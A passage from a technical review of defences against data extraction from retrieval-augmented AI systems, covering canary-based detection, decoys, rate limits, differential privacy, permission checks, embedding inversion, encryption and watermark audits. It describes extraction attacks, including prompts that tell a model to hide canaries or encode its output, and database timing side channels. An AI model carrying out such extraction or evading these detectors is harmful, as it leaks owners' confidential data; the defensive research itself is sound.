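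When a model rewrites protected text, measures of shared wording fall even if the reply still reveals the facts. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested this with 192 documents, each containing three hidden facts. Their output filter deleted any run of eight words that matched protected text. This eliminated copied passages of 20 tokens or more, but an attacker who adapted to each reply still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B in three queries, up from 3.3% after one.

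Human raters judged a small sample of answers from another model, Phi-4-14B, with 18 answers for each defence. Without protection, 66.7% of the answers revealed substantial content from the source. This fell to 55.6% with a summarising instruction, 38.9% with the output filter, and 22.2% with both.

Summarising also lowered accuracy scores on ordinary questions by 4.0 to 7.9 points, though some of that loss may be an artefact of the scoring method, which penalises long answers. Qwen3-8B scored 18.9 when it answered freely and 46.8 when told to be brief. Users who need every step of a procedure would probably notice the loss more than those who want a single fact.

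None of these defences can distinguish a question sent by the IKEA attack from the same question sent by a paying customer, so an owner who blocks the attack's questions also blocks customers who ask them.

### Canaries in the retrieved text

Programmers have long used stack canaries, which are values placed next to sensitive memory. An attack that overwrites the memory usually changes the canary as well, and the program stops. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, apply the idea to retrieved passages. Their system, CanaryRAG, handles a query in three steps:

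1. It inserts random strings of characters at the start of sentences in the retrieved passages. The strings have no meaning, so a model answering an ordinary question almost always leaves them out.
2. As the model writes its answer, CanaryRAG holds back each block of text until it has checked it together with the next block, since a canary may fall across the two. If it finds a canary, it stops the answer.
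3. At the same time, a smaller model gets one of the passages and the user's query, wrapped in an instruction to copy everything out. Here the canaries should appear. If more than one is missing, the query probably contains an order to hide them, and CanaryRAG stops the answer.

The parallel check is meant to catch attackers who know about the canaries. Xie and colleagues wrote attacks that put the request to copy at the end of an innocent question and told the model to leave out strange strings or to disguise its output by encoding or paraphrasing it. Adding the parallel check raised CanaryRAG's detection rate from 51.8% to 94.1% for attacks that suppressed canaries, and from 23.4% to 95.6% for those that disguised the output. CanaryRAG detected 99.2% of attacks that did not try to evade detection.

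The main test used three RAG systems with 500 chunks each. *Pirates of the RAG* and CopyBreak could make up to 1,500 attempts, starting from prompts on the right subject. On the medical store, *Pirates of the RAG* recovered 97.4% of the chunks without a defence and 1.6% with CanaryRAG. False alarms affected 0.08% to 0.15% of ordinary queries. Response times closely matched those of the undefended system because the two models run side by side, but total computation rose to 1.90 times the original.

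These recovery rates assume that the owner never bans anyone. An owner could instead block a user after *k* alarms within *W* queries. If each honest query has a probability *p* of causing a false alarm, and the alarms are independent, the chance of wrongly blocking an honest user is:

P(*X* ≥ *k*) = Σ C(*W*, *i*) · *p*ⁱ · (1 − *p*)^(*W* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *W*

Here *X* is the number of false alarms, and C(*W*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* queries out of *W*. At the highest measured false alarm rate, 0.15%, a limit of three alarms in 100 queries would wrongly block about one honest user in 2,000. A limit of five would wrongly block about one in two million, and most attackers would still reach it within six queries. Real false alarms are unlikely to be independent, though, because someone whose job involves quoting documents might set off one after another. A blocked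 thief can also open another account.

CanaryRAG has little to detect in an IKEA attack, because the answer paraphrases the passages and so contains no canaries, and nothing in the question stops the smaller model from copying the canaries out. Xie and colleagues do not aim to stop such attacks. They argue that paraphrases make a poor copy of a document and that a thief cannot tell them from text the model made up. This argument is good for a novel or a technical manual but weaker for a store of facts.

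Song and colleagues also add material to the model's input, in their case to mislead the attacker. Microsoft's GraphRAG gives the model a table of relations, with each relation's two entities in separate columns. The defence adds two columns of wrong entities under more obvious headings and tells the model to ignore them when answering. The model usually still uses the right entities for ordinary questions, but an extraction prompt that asks for "entities" tends to return the decoys. The F1 of the GRASP attack fell from 66.1 to 14.5 with GPT-4o-mini and from 75.4 to 27.4 with Qwen3 30B, while answer quality barely changed. The decoys also reduced the F1 of four older attacks by 85.3% on average. An attacker who knew about the decoys could try asking for the original columns by name.

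### RAGFort

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) observe that an extraction attack must both move from topic to topic and collect the details within each one. Their defense, *RAGFort*, makes both steps harder.

RAGFort rebuilds the search index to slow an attacker's movement between topics. A clustering program groups the chunks by subject, and RAGFort uses the groups to train a new embedding model that moves chunks on the same topic closer together and chunks on different topics further apart. A query about heart drugs is then less likely to fetch a neighbouring passage on neurology, which the attacker could use to write queries on that topic.

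To protect the details, two language models write the answer together. A draft model proposes the next few tokens and a verifier model checks them. The verifier takes over at a given token when:

max *q* < max *p* − α · D(*p*, *q*) + η · *q*(*z*) / *p*(*z*)

*q* and *p* are the probabilities that the draft and the verifier assign to each possible next token, so max *q* and max *p* show how confident each model is. D(*p*, *q*) measures how much the two distributions differ. The last term compares how likely each model is to reproduce the retrieved chunk *z*, and the constants α and η set the weights. The verifier is therefore more likely to intervene when it is more confident than the draft, or when the draft is much more likely to reproduce the chunk.

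Li and colleagues tested RAGFort against DGEA and CopyBreak on three stores with three language models. On average, RAGFort reduced the share of chunks recovered to 51% of the undefended level. The new index alone reduced it to 75% of that level, and the paired models alone to 83%. In the medical store with Qwen-14B, CopyBreak's recovery rate fell from 57.2% to 28.0%, and the accuracy of ordinary answers fell from 68.2% to 66.6%. The largest loss of accuracy in any test was 2.5 points, on mathematics questions.

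In the same medical test, the computation per answer fell by about half, from 38.0 to 19.4 trillion operations, because a smaller draft model generated much of the text. Xie and colleagues reran RAGFort to compare it with their own system, and found that RAGFort needed 3.25 times the computation of an undefended system and could nearly double response times. The results probably differ because Li and colleagues had some large models to replace with smaller draft models, while the systems in the rerun already used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. An owner who already uses a small model can expect RAGFort to need more computation, and will also have to train the new embedding model and re-index the store.

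The table gives Xie and colleagues' comparison. The recovery and computation columns are averages relative to an undefended system. Answer quality is how closely the system's answers match reference answers in meaning, measured on the medical store. Re-ranking filters out less relevant passages during retrieval.

| Defence | Chunks recovered | Computation | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00× | 1.00× | 0.517 |
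| Re-ranking | 0.98× | 1.06× | 0.518 |
| Summarising | 0.67× | 4.80× | 0.485 |
| RAGFort | 0.60× | 3.25× | 0.493 |
| CanaryRAG | 0.04× | 1.90× | 0.515 |

Summarising takes a lot of computation here because a model condenses each retrieved chunk separately. Xie and colleagues designed the winning system and adapted the attacks used to test it, so an independent test might show weaker results. Both teams also counted a chunk as stolen only if the attacker's text was close to the original in both wording and meaning. The comparison therefore reveals little about how well RAGFort or CanaryRAG protects against an attacker who collects facts in paraphrase.

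### How many queries a patient attacker needs

Rate limits work best against attackers who need data quickly. Song and colleagues allowed each user ten queries a minute and blocked any query that shared too many words with another in a window of five. The attacker kept to the limit, mixed harmless questions with the attack queries and combined the results afterwards. The F1 score of the attack, GRASP, fell only from 66.1 to 65.2. At its maximum of ten queries per entity, GRASP would need only 50 minutes to attack 50 entities, plus the time taken by the harmless questions.

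The size of the store affects how well a query limit protects it more than the limit per minute does. At ten queries a minute, the 208 to 997 queries that SNAPRAG needed for half of a 1,000-document store would take between 21 minutes and an hour and 40 minutes. A cap of 100 queries a day would extend that to between three and ten days, which would not stop a competitor. For a store the size of Lilli's, the minimum of 368,000 queries would take nearly 26 days at ten a minute and about ten years at 100 a day. A daily cap can therefore protect a very large store from wholesale copying by one account, but not a small store or the most valuable part of a large one. An attacker with 50 accounts could cut the ten years to about ten weeks.

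Most published tests of defences involve much less patient attackers. Of the 118 studies that Liu, Wang and colleagues reviewed, 51 gave the attacker a single query and 25 allowed no interactive queries at all. Only 11 let the attacker send several queries and adapt to the replies. In all, 108 of the studies reported that their defence improved protection, but this is less reassuring because so few tested it against an attacker who could adapt.

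### Adding noise or rewriting the store

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much any one document can affect what the system reveals. If *D* and *D′* are two stores that differ by one document, then for any set *S* of possible answers:

P(answer in *S* | *D*) ≤ e^ε · P(answer in *S* | *D′*)

A small ε means an attacker can learn little about whether a particular document is in the store. The system achieves this by adding random noise, for instance to the choice of the next word. Each answer adds to the total ε, so the guarantee weakens as queries accumulate.

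Private-RAG, a method described by Liu, Wang and colleagues, tracks this allowance separately for each document and permanently stops retrieving a document once its allowance is used up. It answered hundreds of queries at an ε of about 10, whereas simply adding up the privacy loss from each answer would have required an ε of about 1,000. An ε of 10 is still a weak formal guarantee, because it allows a document's presence to make an answer up to 22,000 times more likely, though actual leakage may be far lower. Popular documents are also likely to become unavailable first, which is a drawback for a paid service.

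Abouelenein and Torki (2026) instead apply differential privacy when building the store. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that this reduced an attacker's accuracy at guessing whether a document was in the store from 70.2% to 53.6%, close to chance, and lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by 2.6%. That loss is modest, but guessing whether a document is present is a different attack from copying its contents.

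Song and colleagues tested a related method, privacy-aware decoding, against GRASP. This method adds noise as the model chooses each token, with more noise for tokens that seem likely to leak data. With Qwen3 30B, a moderate setting reduced answer quality by 13.8%, while GRASP kept 92.8% of its effectiveness. More noise reduced extraction but made the answers much worse.

Another approach is to search a synthetic copy of the store. SAGE uses language models to rewrite every document before indexing, keeping its meaning but not its wording, so the answering system never has the original text to reveal. Qi and colleagues tested it on the Harry Potter and Pokémon stores, where it reduced the average similarity in meaning between retrieved text and answers to 53.1 across all attacks. This was better than summarising or instructing the model not to reveal its sources. They measured leakage and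 expense but not the accuracy of ordinary answers. A faithful rewrite should keep most answers correct because it preserves the facts, but a thief can still extract those facts.

Removing identifying details can also make retrieval worse. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite an anonymisation method that made searches miss up to 35% of the relevant documents. SAGE's most obvious drawback is the money and time its rewriting takes. Qi and colleagues put these at $1.60 and two hours for the 1,300 Pokémon entries, and $217.50 and more than ten days for 112,000 medical conversations. Rewriting the 517,000 Enron emails would take 22.6 billion tokens, about $6,100 and more than ten days.

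## Access permissions, encryption and keys

Access permissions can limit what a thief can reach even when the owner cannot tell the thief's questions from a customer's. If the search returns only documents that the user is allowed to read, an extraction attack can take no more than those documents. Encryption protects the store against people who bypass the search and take the data directly.

### Permissions at the point of retrieval

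To enforce permissions during retrieval, the owner attaches an access list to each chunk at indexing. The list names the users, teams or roles that may read the chunk. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, define the permitted results for a question *q* from a user *u* as:

{ *d* in *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and P(*u*, *d*) = permit }

*D* is the store, *d* is a document, θ is a minimum relevance and P is the owner's permission policy. The second condition is needed because a search engine ranks by relevance alone, and a confidential file may be the best match.

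Checking permissions after the model has written its answer is too late. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an insurance officer who may see claim 4471 but not claim 4472. If she asks what the company usually pays for flood damage on a street, and the system retrieves claim 4472, the model might answer that one household received £60,000 after a dispute about a blocked drain. A filter that looks for claim numbers and names would find neither. To catch the leak, the filter would have to trace every statement back to a document after the model has blended several documents together.

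A check between the search and the model avoids this problem, and the documentation for OpenFGA, an open-source permission system, recommends one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* considers this check insufficient on its own, because the store has already released the forbidden chunk by the time the check runs, and a single fault in the check would let the chunk through. It recommends also filtering during the search and keeping the most sensitive documents in a separate store.

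Arceo and Narsing tested permission checks on 300 documents divided equally among finance, engineering and legal departments. Without the checks, 98% to 100% of questions about another department's documents returned at least one forbidden chunk, and with them none did. The checks added about 19 milliseconds, mostly to confirm the user's identity, while the language model took three to seven seconds. Ninety prompts designed to trick the system failed, because the wording of a prompt cannot change which documents the user may retrieve. The checks have to run on the owner's server, because a user could modify software on their own device to skip them.

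### What goes wrong with one shared index

The simplest design puts everyone's documents in one index, searches all of it, and then discards the results the user isn't allowed to read. Forbidden documents take up places in the top *k* results, so the user may be left with nothing. Arceo and Narsing fetched five times as many chunks as they needed before filtering. No forbidden chunk reached the user. The system found all five of the best permitted chunks in a store of 100, but only 10% of them in a store of 1,000 and 0.2% in a store of 50,000. A database that applies the permissions while it searches avoids this problem.

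A shared index can also reveal documents that it never returns. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, attacked PostgreSQL, a widely used database, by measuring how long it took to respond. For some queries, PostgreSQL finds matching rows before it checks permissions, so:

response time ≈ time to search + time to check permissions on the matches

If nothing matches, the second term is close to zero. An attacker can therefore ask for records with an identity number in a certain range and, even when the answer is empty, tell from the delay whether a hidden record matched. Halving the range each time finds a nine-digit number in about 30 steps, though each step may need several measurements. Espiritu and Cash then combined conditions to work out which values belonged to the same record. They also attacked the text search systems Elasticsearch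 and OpenSearch, using relevance scores that depend partly on hidden documents to recover hidden words letter by letter.

Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, report some of the best results for permissions. They kept documents, embeddings and permissions together in PostgreSQL. In tests on 50,000 documents, this eliminated document leaks between customers and cut response times for searches within one customer's data by 74%, compared with a conventional system of separate databases. But counting leaked documents misses information that an attacker can infer from how long queries take. This risk is greatest when analysts or hacked applications can query the database directly, because chatbot users have less control over the query.

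Giving each role its own index solves the search problem but takes more storage, because a document that ten roles may read needs ten copies. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot!*, measure the opposite cost, of searching a shared index, with an inflation factor:

λ = items in the index / items in the index that the role may read

When users may read only part of a shared index, the search has to consider more candidates to find the same number of permitted results. If a hospital's billing staff may read one-twentieth of the index, the search has to consider roughly 20 times as many. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra group documents that exactly the same roles may read, then copy or merge groups until they reach a storage limit. The version of their method that is faster to build answered queries 2.2 to 4.2 times as fast as an earlier system, SIEVE. For users who may read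 most of the store, searching a single index with a filter still takes less computation.

All of these methods depend on correct access lists. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that defences for systems combining graph and text search remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the documents' labels were wrong. Asking a language model to decide who may read what is not yet a good substitute. *ARBITER* (2025) tried this with invented roles and reached 85% accuracy.

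Graphs need a permission check at every step of a search. A user may have permission to see a drug's node but not the edge that links it to an unannounced trial. Xu and colleagues describe a defence, Retrieval Pivot, that checks permissions each time the search follows an edge. Descriptions in the graph can still reveal restricted information, because a language model may have written one description from several documents with different access lists. The safest rule is probably to show a description only to people who are allowed to read all its sources.

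### Recovering text from embeddings

Text can be recovered from its embedding, but some owners encrypt their documents and leave the embeddings readable because they assume a list of numbers reveals little. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris et al., 2023) introduced Vec2Text, which recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly in its best test.

Vec2Text uses two trained models. The first produces an initial guess at the text from the stolen embedding. The attacker embeds this guess with the same embedding model the owner used, and the second model compares the result with the stolen embedding and revises the text. The attacker repeats this until the two embeddings stop getting closer.

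In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied the method to newer commercial models. They used texts of 60 to 80 characters, allowed at most five revisions, and ignored differences in capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Embedding model | Health-related prompts recovered exactly (%) | General prompts recovered exactly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4 | 24.5 |
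| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6 | 18.5 |
| GTR-base (an older open model) | 14.8 | 11.1 |

These rates are lower than the 2023 figure, but the tests used different texts and a less thorough search, so they do not show that embeddings have become safer. The health prompts may have been easier to recover because many began with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". Most chunks in a knowledge base are longer than 80 characters and would probably be harder to recover word for word. A thief may still learn a lot from an imperfect copy, though Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often names and numbers were recovered correctly.

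Training the two models for OpenAI's embeddings took about 62 hours on five graphics processors. Newer attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* describes ALGEN (2025), which needs only a small number of stolen embeddings and access to the owner's embedding model. ALGEN learns to convert the owner's embeddings into those of the attacker's own model, which has already learned to turn embeddings into text. Zero2Text (2026) needs no training. A language model proposes sentences, and the attack keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one. The attack must query the owner's embedding model, which anyone can do if the model is commercial.

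Embeddings of page images are also at risk. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) attacked indexes that store a separate embedding for each small patch of a page, and found that shuffling the patches was not enough to protect them. It concluded that owners should protect such an index as carefully as the pages. They should also protect backups this carefully, since backups often contain the index without the documents.

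### Encrypting stored data

Encryption at rest scrambles files on the disk, so someone who steals a disk or a backup gets nothing useful without the key. The server decrypts the data before searching, so search results don't change, and the extra delay is usually small. But the server needs access to the key whenever it runs. A database also decrypts data for any command it accepts, so disk encryption would not have stopped the injection attack on McKinsey's Lilli.

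Separate keys for each user limit how much one stolen key can unlock. Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025), in *Privacy-Aware RAG*, propose a scheme that works as follows:

1. Each user gets a random 256-bit key. The system encrypts that user's chunks and embeddings with it, and adds a code that reveals tampering.
2. When the user asks a question, the system fetches all of that user's records, checks the codes and decrypts the records.
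3. The system combines these records with any public documents and runs an ordinary similarity search.

Encrypting a user's records hides them from other users and from anyone who copies only the database, but not from the server, which has both the key and the readable records during a query. Encryption does not affect ranking accuracy because the system searches decrypted embeddings. The delay depends on how much the system must decrypt. A modern processor can decrypt 100,000 embeddings of 1,536 numbers each, about 600 megabytes, in roughly a second, but a store 100 times larger would take too long to decrypt for every question. Keeping a decrypted copy in memory would avoid this delay but expose more data to an intruder.

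The scheme suits personal records better than a company library. If 40 employees may read a report, the system needs either 40 encrypted copies or a key that all 40 share. Zhou, Feng and Yang also describe a second scheme, in which each record contains the key to the next one. That scheme derives every user's first key from one master key, so anyone who stole the master key could unlock everyone's records.

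### Searching without decrypting

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers. A partially homomorphic scheme supports only some operations, such as adding encrypted numbers and multiplying them by known ones. That is enough to compare an encrypted question *q* with a readable document *d*. From the encrypted values E(*q*₁), …, E(*q*ₙ), the server can calculate:

E(*q*₁*d*₁ + *q*₂*d*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*d*ₙ)

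The result is the encrypted similarity score, which only the user can decrypt.

*RemoteRAG* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to hide questions from a cloud service. Scoring a million documents this way took 2.72 hours, so the system narrows the search first. The user's device adds random noise to the question's embedding and sends the result to the server, which selects the nearest documents (160 in the main speed test). The device then sends the exact embedding in encrypted form, decrypts the 160 scores it receives, and requests the best five documents. This took 0.67 seconds, compared with about 3 milliseconds for an ordinary search, and never missed a document that the ordinary search found.

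The noisy embedding still reveals some information about the question. At the noise level used in the speed test, the text Vec2Text recovered scored about 30 out of 100 for similarity to the original question, down from about 50 without noise. More importantly for the data owner, RemoteRAG protects only the question. The user keeps the key, but the server stores all the documents in readable form, so anyone who steals the server can read them.

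Distance-preserving encryption also protects the document embeddings. It scrambles them but keeps similar items close together, so ordinary search software still works. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (2026) reports that encrypting a batch of 128 queries added only 15 milliseconds. The score for how much wording an inversion attack recovered fell from 83.0 to 12.4 on a similar scale. Stronger encryption settings require the system to fetch more documents, which can make the results less precise.

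However, the server can still see which records come back together. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *More Than You Expect!*, used this to work out what encrypted records are about. For two records *j* and *l*, they calculated:

*W* = |*Q*ⱼ ∩ *Q*ₗ| / |*Q*ⱼ ∪ *Q*ₗ|

*Q*ⱼ is the set of queries that returned record *j*, so *W* is 1 if the two records always appear together and 0 if they never do. Pairs with a high *W* tend to share a subject. An attacker who already knew the subjects of 1% of the records could infer the subjects of the rest with 84.3% accuracy on the easiest of four datasets and 27.8% on the hardest. A hospital's server could therefore reveal which patients have heart disease without revealing the text of their notes.

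### Is encryption too slow?

Wang and colleagues argue that strong encryption is impractical for interactive GraphRAG because the system would have to decrypt large parts of the graph for every query. Some recent measurements support this view. *GoldenRetriever* (2026) cuts the time for a fully encrypted search from 4.6 hours to about 17.5 minutes with no loss of accuracy, but that is still too slow for a chatbot.

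Other methods are now fast enough. Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Spruce*, hide both the documents and the questions by dividing the data between two cloud companies. Each bit *x* of an embedding becomes two bits:

*x* = *a* ⊕ *b*

The symbol ⊕ gives 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ. The owner picks *a* at random and chooses *b* to make the equation true, so neither cloud can learn *x* from its own bit. A search then has four steps:

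1. In advance, the owner gives every document a 128-bit code that is similar for similar documents. Each cloud gets one half of every divided code and embedding, plus a copy of the documents encrypted with a key that only the organisation's users hold.
2. The user's device divides the question's code in the same way. The two clouds jointly count how many bits differ between this code and each document's code, and identify the documents below a set limit.
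3. The device collects both halves of the embeddings for these candidates, typically several hundred to 2,000 of them, and ranks them exactly.
4. The device fetches the best documents in a way that conceals its choice from the clouds, and decrypts them.

The short codes account for most of the speed. With the same protection, comparing full embeddings took 9.4 minutes per query for a million documents. Spruce took 0.21 to 2.97 seconds on four collections of 383,000 to 5.42 million documents, and kept 95.2% to 97.8% of the ranking quality of an ordinary search. A faster version that searches only the most promising part of the store took 0.06 to 1.09 seconds and kept 93.9% to 97.3%. In the same tests, RemoteRAG took 5.2 to 14.3 seconds, far longer than in the test in its own paper, so these timings depend heavily on the set-up.

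An extra second is tolerable when the model itself needs several seconds to answer, so encryption is no longer always too slow for interactive use. However, Spruce's timings assume a very fast connection of 10 gigabits per second between the clouds. At 100 megabits, the faster version took up to 8.64 seconds. At 1 gigabit, Spruce could serve only 185 queries an hour when searching all of the largest collection. Searching part of the store and adding a small server run by the owner raised this to 5,826. The two cloud companies still see which documents become candidates, and the protection fails if they combine their data.

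Spruce also searches documents, while Wang and colleagues wrote about graphs. A question that follows several edges in a graph might need a private search for each edge, and the delays would add up. After any of these searches, the language model needs the passages in readable form, so an owner who sends them to an outside company's model is trusting that company with them.

### Protected hardware

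Protected hardware keeps the data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside the processor. The owner's key service releases the key only after receiving signed proof from the processor that it is running the approved program. This hides the data from the cloud company's staff and from other software on the machine, including the operating system.

The search program works on readable data inside the protected area, so the ranking is the same as usual. The delay should be much shorter than with homomorphic encryption, although moving data in and out of the protected area takes some time. Hua and Xiao designed Spruce to work without protected hardware, and none of the rival systems they timed uses it, so their results can't be used for a direct comparison.

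An owner using protected hardware has to trust the chip's maker and the approved program. Researchers have extracted secrets from such processors by measuring timing and by tapping the connection to the memory. Exploiting a flaw in the search program is simpler, because the hardware protects a program even if it is faulty.

### If a thief takes the server and its keys

Arceo and Narsing's security claims do not cover a hacked server. Wang and colleagues assume that nobody steals the key used to filter out their false facts. A skilled intruder may well stay on a running server long enough to copy the data and any keys in its memory. What the intruder gets depends on where each method keeps its keys.

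| Protection | Location of the key during a query | What the thief gets |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions alone | No key | Everything |
| Encryption at rest | On the server, or in a service it can call | Everything |
| A key for each user | In the server's memory | Records of people who use the system during the break-in, or everyone's if the master key is there |
| RemoteRAG | On the user's device | All documents, but only noisy versions of the questions |
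| Spruce, one cloud | On the user's device | Encrypted documents, unreadable halves of embeddings, and lists of candidates |
| Spruce, both clouds | On the user's device | Encrypted documents and readable embeddings |
| Protected hardware | Inside the processor | Encrypted memory, or everything if the thief controls the search program or extracts the key |

A thief who compromises both of Spruce's clouds could try to recover the text of encrypted documents from their embeddings. Moving keys to users' devices also gives thieves another target, since one stolen laptop may hold a key that opens the whole store.

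Permissions and encryption cannot stop a thief from privately using a readable copy, and the owner may have to rely on the courts. US law (18 U.S.C. § 1839) protects information as a trade secret only if the owner "has taken reasonable measures to keep such information secret", and the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive similarly requires "reasonable steps under the circumstances".

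## Watermarks in the wording of documents

Permissions and encryption protect the owner's own system, but they do not help a publisher who suspects that another company's chatbot is answering from articles the company never licensed. The publisher can judge only from the chatbot's replies.

Jovanović, Staab and colleagues (2024) call this problem RAG dataset inference in *WARD*. The owner may alter the documents before publishing them, and must then reach one verdict on the whole collection, preferably with few questions. EU copyright law lets owners opt out of some uses of their work in AI, but an opt-out is hard to enforce if nobody can check whether a service respects it. A false accusation would be embarrassing and possibly expensive, so Jovanović and colleagues want a test with a known chance of error. The test should also become more accurate with more questions and work against an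 operator who tries to hide the documents.

### Tests that need no watermark

The simplest tests leave the documents as they are:

- SIB sends the system the opening of a document. It counts the document as present if the reply is close to it in meaning and reads as predictable text.
- AAG asks the system outright whether the document is among the passages it has retrieved.
- FACTS uses a language model to write a question that only a reader of the document should be able to answer. It counts the document as present if the system answers.

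Each test assesses one document. To assess a whole collection, Jovanović and colleagues calculated the share of documents that a test flagged. They compared this share with a cut-off halfway between the typical shares for systems that used the collection and systems that did not.

Several sources often report the same facts, which makes it hard to tell which one a chatbot used. If five newspapers cover a factory fire and a chatbot gives the number of people hurt, the number may have come from any of them. Common test collections, such as the Enron emails, have little of this overlap, and models may also have been trained on them.

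Jovanović and colleagues therefore built FARAD, a collection of articles about invented people and events. GPT-4o extracted five key facts and ten minor ones from each source article. Four language models then each wrote an article that included all the key facts and two of the minor ones, and they could add quotations and opinions. The four articles based on each source tell much the same story in different words.

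In the easy version, where the store held only one article from each group, FACTS made no mistakes. In the hard version, a store without the owner's article held three others with the same key facts. A system could answer from those, and FACTS then wrongly flagged it as using the owner's article. For SIB, a cut-off of about 0.4 worked for every model in the easy version, but no single cut-off worked for all of them in the hard one. SIB and AAG also missed systems that did use the owner's articles when a system prompt told the model not to discuss its sources.

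*Who Stole Your Data?* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on a similar collection with GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0. AAG and FACTS were right every time when each fact appeared in only one document. When documents shared facts, both tests flagged the innocent system in all ten runs with every model. AAG fails here because a model that has retrieved a similar article may wrongly confirm that it has the owner's article.

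### Red and green tokens

The same facts can be stated in different words, and a red-green watermark hides a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced this watermark in 2023 to identify text written by a language model.

A model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a score, which determines its probability. The watermarking software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens. It then adds a bonus, δ, to the score of each green token. If the green tokens had a combined probability *p* before the bonus, their new probability is:

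*p′* = *p* · e^δ / (*p* · e^δ + 1 − *p*)

A bonus of 3.5 raises the combined probability of the green tokens from 25% to 92%. But if the model gives red tokens a 99.9% probability, the same bonus raises the green tokens to only about 3%. The watermark is therefore stronger where the model has a choice of words, and very weak in a formula or a line of code.

The division into red and green usually changes from one token to the next, so no particular word stands out to a reader. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the division and count the green tokens. The z-score shows whether there are more of them than chance would produce:

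z = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(γ(1 − γ)*T*)

*T* is the number of tokens, *g* is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. Text without the watermark should have about γ*T* green tokens, so the numerator is the surplus. The denominator is how much the count typically varies by chance. Jovanović and colleagues require a z of at least 4, which a system that did not use the watermarked documents should reach about once in 32,000 tests.

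Suppose γ is 0.25 and the owner has one reply of 400 tokens. By chance, 100 of them would be green, and the denominator is √75, or about 8.7. A z of 4 therefore requires 135 green tokens, a share about 8.7 percentage points above chance. With a hundred such replies, the owner has 40,000 tokens, of which 10,000 would be green by chance. The denominator is √7,500, or about 86.6, so the owner needs 10,347 green tokens, which is only 0.9 percentage points above chance.

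This matters because a chatbot mostly rewrites what it retrieves, which removes much of the pattern. If the replies keep a surplus of just one percentage point, 75 of them together are enough for proof, though no single reply would be.

### How WARD audits a service

WARD applies this watermark to documents instead of to a chatbot's answers:

1. Before publication, the owner has a language model rephrase each document with a bias towards green tokens. Jovanović and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, a green share of 0.25 and a bonus of 3.5.
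2. For each document, the owner writes one open-ended question about its content.
3. The owner sends these probe queries to the suspect service and saves the replies. If the documents are in the store, the service should retrieve them, and the model should reuse some of their wording.
4. The owner pools the replies, counts the green tokens and calculates a single z-score.

To keep the test fair, the owner has to write the questions from the original documents, because a question based on the watermarked version can carry green wording into the reply. Jovanović and colleagues found that this greatly increased false accusations. The owner must also count each repeated sequence of tokens only once, since the formula assumes tokens are independent.

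A high score shows that watermarked text reached the store, but not how it got there. The operator might have taken it from a site that had republished the article with permission. WARD also cannot protect anything the owner published before adding the watermark.

### WARD's results in 2024

Jovanović and colleagues tested WARD on GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, with 200 watermarked documents in stores of 800 or 3,000 documents. They gave each model either a simple system prompt or a protective one that banned copying or discussing the sources, and ran every combination five times.

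WARD identified every system that used the protected documents and flagged no innocent one. In the hard version of FARAD, it reached full accuracy with at most 80 documents and one question per document. An innocent system would match the weakest correct detection by chance about once in a billion tests. The most suspicious score from an innocent system would occur by chance about once in 700 tests, far short of the threshold for flagging a system. A few dozen innocent runs are too few to confirm an error rate of one in 32,000, but the scores of innocent systems were spread roughly as the theory predicts.

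The main tests assumed that the search would always retrieve the right document. A real search using OpenAI's embeddings retrieved it for 93.6% of the questions, and WARD was still fully accurate. An owner with few documents can ask several questions about each, since four questions on each of 25 documents worked about as well as one on each of 100.

An operator who takes only part of a collection is harder to catch, because questions about the missing documents weaken the signal. WARD still detected the copying in a system using Llama 3.1 70B and the simple prompt when the store held just 20% of the documents. With GPT-3.5 and the protective prompt, errors began when the store held only 80%.

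At November 2024 prices, asking a hundred questions cost less than one dollar for each of the commercial models tested. For GPT-3.5, the cost was $0.63, based on a generous estimate of reply length.

The bigger drawback is that the owner has to publish rewritten documents. GPT-4o rated a sample of 100 originals at 0.903 out of 1 on average and their watermarked versions at 0.898. The rewriting averaged 0.933 on a measure of how well it kept the meaning, where 1 is a perfect match. Despite these averages, it made some changes that some owners could not accept. In an example from Jovanović and colleagues, it changed a company founder's words inside quotation marks, which no newspaper could publish. In a later test on Chinese poems, a chatbot's score for literary appreciation fell from 0.908 to 0.719 when it worked from versions that WARD had rewritten.

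A larger bonus does not solve this. Jovanović and colleagues found that values between 2.5 and 4.5 worked best. Above 4.5, the text got worse and the chatbot passed on less of its wording.

### Watermarked canary documents

The poetry result comes from *Dataset Protection via Watermarked Canaries in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which leaves the owner's documents unchanged and adds a few watermarked ones. These canaries are whole documents meant to reveal when another service uses the data, unlike the random strings that CanaryRAG inserts to detect extraction.

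To make a canary, a language model extracts the topic, style and length of a real document from the collection. It then invents entities that fit the topic and describes how they are related. A second model, biased towards green tokens, writes this up as an article. The owner also gets a question that can be answered only from the new article. Detection works as in WARD, by pooling the replies and computing a z-score.

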